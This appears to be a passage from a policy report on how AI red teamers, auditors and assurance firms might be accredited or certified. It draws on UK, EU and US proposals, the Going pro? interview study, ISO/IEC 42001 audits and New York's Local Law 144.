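The UK government's recent announcements have focused more on the companies that build the most advanced models than on testers. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said that the AI Security Institute would play a significant part in shaping technical standards. The same day, the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out how it would work with developers on best practice, which could later inform formal standards. The institute said it was not trying to impose requirements. These standards would apply to developers rather than testers, though testers would benefit from having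 agreed standards to test against.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes a more direct role for the institute. The institute would help write requirements for firms that test AI in sensitive areas such as critical national infrastructure, and UKAS would assess firms against them. This would resemble CHECK, in which a technical agency sets the rules. It would also combine the institute's experience of attacking models with UKAS's experience of assessing organisations.

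Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that their proposal would require ministers to widen the institute's remit and could overstretch its technical staff. They also want British firms to do the most sensitive work. That might be sensible for security, but only two of the first four firms with CREST's AI testing accreditation are from the UK.

They also describe how easily even a government tester can lose access to models. The institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access only after 17 days. An accredited private firm would have much less influence over a developer than the institute does.

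### What people in the trade said

The roadmap followed a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. For the study, *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who worked in AI assurance, standards, training or model evaluation about how the trade could become a profession.

The interviewees broadly agreed that the work requires technical knowledge, an understanding of law and policy, and experience of managing risk. They also agreed that hardly anyone has deep expertise in all three, so a team of specialists is better than a group of generalists. This is in tension with the UK's decision to start by certifying individuals. A client could hire a tester with an excellent certificate and still get a poor assessment because, for example, nobody on the team understood housing law.

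Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks for different specialisms, with some shared skills. The tracks might need frequent changes. One interviewee estimated that the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If that guess is roughly right, a certificate in testing chatbots would be weak evidence that someone could test an agent.

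The interviewees disagreed on the details. Some thought that only work with a precise regulatory meaning should count as an "audit", while others used the word loosely because clients understood it. Nearly everyone wanted some form of accreditation or certification, but they disagreed about who should provide it. People from several organisations suggested that their own was best placed to lead on standards.

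This is useful evidence about what practitioners want, but fifteen people are a small group, and some of them had a stake in certification. Like the earlier interviews with penetration testers, the study did not measure whether certified people did better work. Groves and colleagues concluded that certification was worth pursuing but was "not a silver bullet". The Ada Lovelace Institute has since joined the consortium, so it is now helping to carry out the kind of plan it studied.

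Their definition of independence is stricter than the everyday one. They call an assessment "third-party" only if the assessor has no contract with the organisation it assesses. A firm that the housing association hires to test its chatbot would be "second-party", whatever accreditation it holds, because the association pays it. They add that the distinction is often unclear in practice. A buyer reading someone else's test report may still want to ask who chose and paid the tester.

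### Why approving auditors is different

The most developed AI accreditation is for certifiers, who audit companies against the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. The UK government thought certifying management systems might be the most practical way to improve assurance firms in the near term. This certification is easier to organise than accreditation for red teaming because auditors work from a written list of requirements.

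Suppose a standard requires an organisation to assess how its AI could affect people. The auditor asks the housing association for its assessment of the chatbot and decides whether it meets the standard. An accreditation body can send someone to watch the audit and check the auditor's decision against the same text. A red teamer looks for a failure that nobody has written down, so an observer can confirm that the tester works carefully, but not that the tester has found the worst problem.

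Even the auditors' easier task has proved hard to do consistently. Several people told Groves and colleagues that ISO/IEC 42001 often requires only that a process exists, not that it works well. One said that a company could meet some of the criteria with very little effort or an enormous amount. Others found the standard so general that two assessors in the same industry might interpret it differently. An accredited certifier might therefore do its job properly and still approve an association with a two-page impact assessment.

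The EU's AI Act creates a similar job for products by requiring an outside body to approve some high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. European standards organisations are turning the Act's broad requirements into detailed standards, and authorities will presume that a product that meets these standards complies with the law. The outside body may test the product, but its main task is to decide whether the product meets the requirements. To recognise good red teamers, a government would also need to know what they can find when the requirements do not specify where to look.

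### What the EU asks of external evaluators

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to adversarial testing. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for large models. If a model might pose a large-scale risk to society, the developer is expected to have "adequately qualified" independent evaluators test it, as well as running its own tests.

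There are two main exceptions. The developer does not need outside evaluators if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or safer. It also does not need them if it searched early but found no one suitable, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Evaluators should have expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience of evaluating models, and good information security. These conditions are sensible but require no particular credential. The developer first decides who qualifies, although it has a commercial interest in a quick and favourable test. The second exception also depends on this decision, since a developer with very demanding criteria might truthfully report that it found nobody qualified. An accreditation scheme that officials trusted would make it easier to check both who qualifies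 and whether the exception applies.

The code also calls for giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access but describes that access only in general terms. In practice, evaluators usually get limited access, information and time.

### Bills and guidance in the United States

In the United States, the proposal closest to a licence for AI evaluators came from California. As Groves and colleagues described it in mid-2025, when it was still a proposal, Senate Bill 813 would let the state's Attorney General certify private organisations to assess developers and their AI systems. The bill calls these multi-stakeholder regulatory organisations. The quality of their assessments would depend heavily on what evidence of skill the Attorney General required.

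In Congress, the Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) AI Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines on internal and external assurance. Groves and colleagues list the bill among proposals to make assurance compulsory, but the guidelines would be voluntary. The version they cite lapsed without becoming law when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

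NIST already publishes an AI Risk Management Framework. Many of the people interviewed for *Going pro?* used it, although it is not a formal standard. It is mainly for companies managing their own risks and does not set out how to recognise a competent tester.

The US government also works on evaluation methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the EU, Japan and Singapore. In July, the network published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) to guide third-party evaluators. The AI Security Institute (2026) noted that it is the network's first such document. Guidance like this does not identify good evaluators, but an accreditation body could later use it as a basis for judging a firm's methods.

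### What evaluators and developers propose themselves

Some researchers want a private profession to do much of the checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that commercial and non-profit auditors should verify what leading developers claim about safety and security. These auditors would get deep access to confidential information and would compare developers' systems and practices with relevant standards. This would reduce reliance on companies "grading their own homework" and on governments having enough experts of their own.

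Such an auditor would do more than a red teamer. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards block 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack. A red teamer would try to get past the safeguards. An auditor would also want to know how the developer arrived at 99%, which requests it left out and whether the figure describes the model now on sale. The developer's clients would benefit from both kinds of work, but someone good at one may be poor at the other.

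Many of the standards that auditors would apply under the plan do not exist yet, a problem that also held back accreditation in the UK. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) suggests letting evaluation methods develop "in parallel to longer-term standards". The forum represents large AI developers, which have an interest in avoiding fixed rules for as long as possible, but a rule written too early may still be a bad one.

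### Should accreditation wait for agreed methods?

Supporters of early action point out that companies are already buying AI assurance. techUK reports that investors ask for evidence of it and that insurers take it into account. Without a scheme, these buyers must judge each firm for themselves. Some participants in Groves and colleagues' study thought that even an imperfect standard would give the trade a shared direction. The researchers argued that a lack of firm evidence about what works should not delay efforts to use assurance, as long as the rules can change as people learn.

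Others in the study worried that a poor standard would turn assurance into a formality, even if it was only meant to be temporary. Several mentioned New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law tells auditors to calculate an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for one group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

Suppose a tool recommends 30 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for interview. The impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.30 = 1, a perfect score, but a tool that picked names at random would also score about 1. An auditor could therefore follow the law and never discover that the tool was useless at choosing candidates. Some interviewees still saw the law as progress because it got employers used to being audited.

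A weak requirement can also be hard to remove. Once firms have paid for a badge and training companies have written courses for it, they have a reason to oppose a harder version. Old exams can linger too, as ISTQB's first AI testing exam has. The public may also trust the badge too much. In a UK survey cited by Groves and colleagues, 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools already needed a certificate before being sold.

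Burges Salmon reports that in 2024 the AI Security Institute thought the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. That is a good reason not to promise a client that a chatbot is safe, but certifying a tester is less ambitious. An assessor can check whether a tester keeps proper records and reports failed attempts honestly, even if neither of them could tell whether the chatbot is secure.

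The case for acting early is therefore much stronger for some requirements than for others. Rules on confidentiality, conflicts of interest and keeping logs could start now, because they do not depend on which attacks work this year and mistakes in them would be easy to correct. Requirements to report what access testers had and how many attempts they made could also start now. A rule that prescribed particular attacks would be much riskier, because it could soon reward firms for running tests that no longer found anything. If a scheme needs such a rule, the rule should expire after a year unless someone shows it is still useful.

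Before it recommends a certification scheme, the consortium could find out how mature the methods are by giving the same chatbot to five or six capable teams, with equal access and time, and comparing the serious problems they report. If most teams found the same ones, an examiner would have a reasonable basis for deciding what every tester should be able to find. If each team reported different ones, the consortium would do better to certify how testers work and report, and let them choose their attacks.
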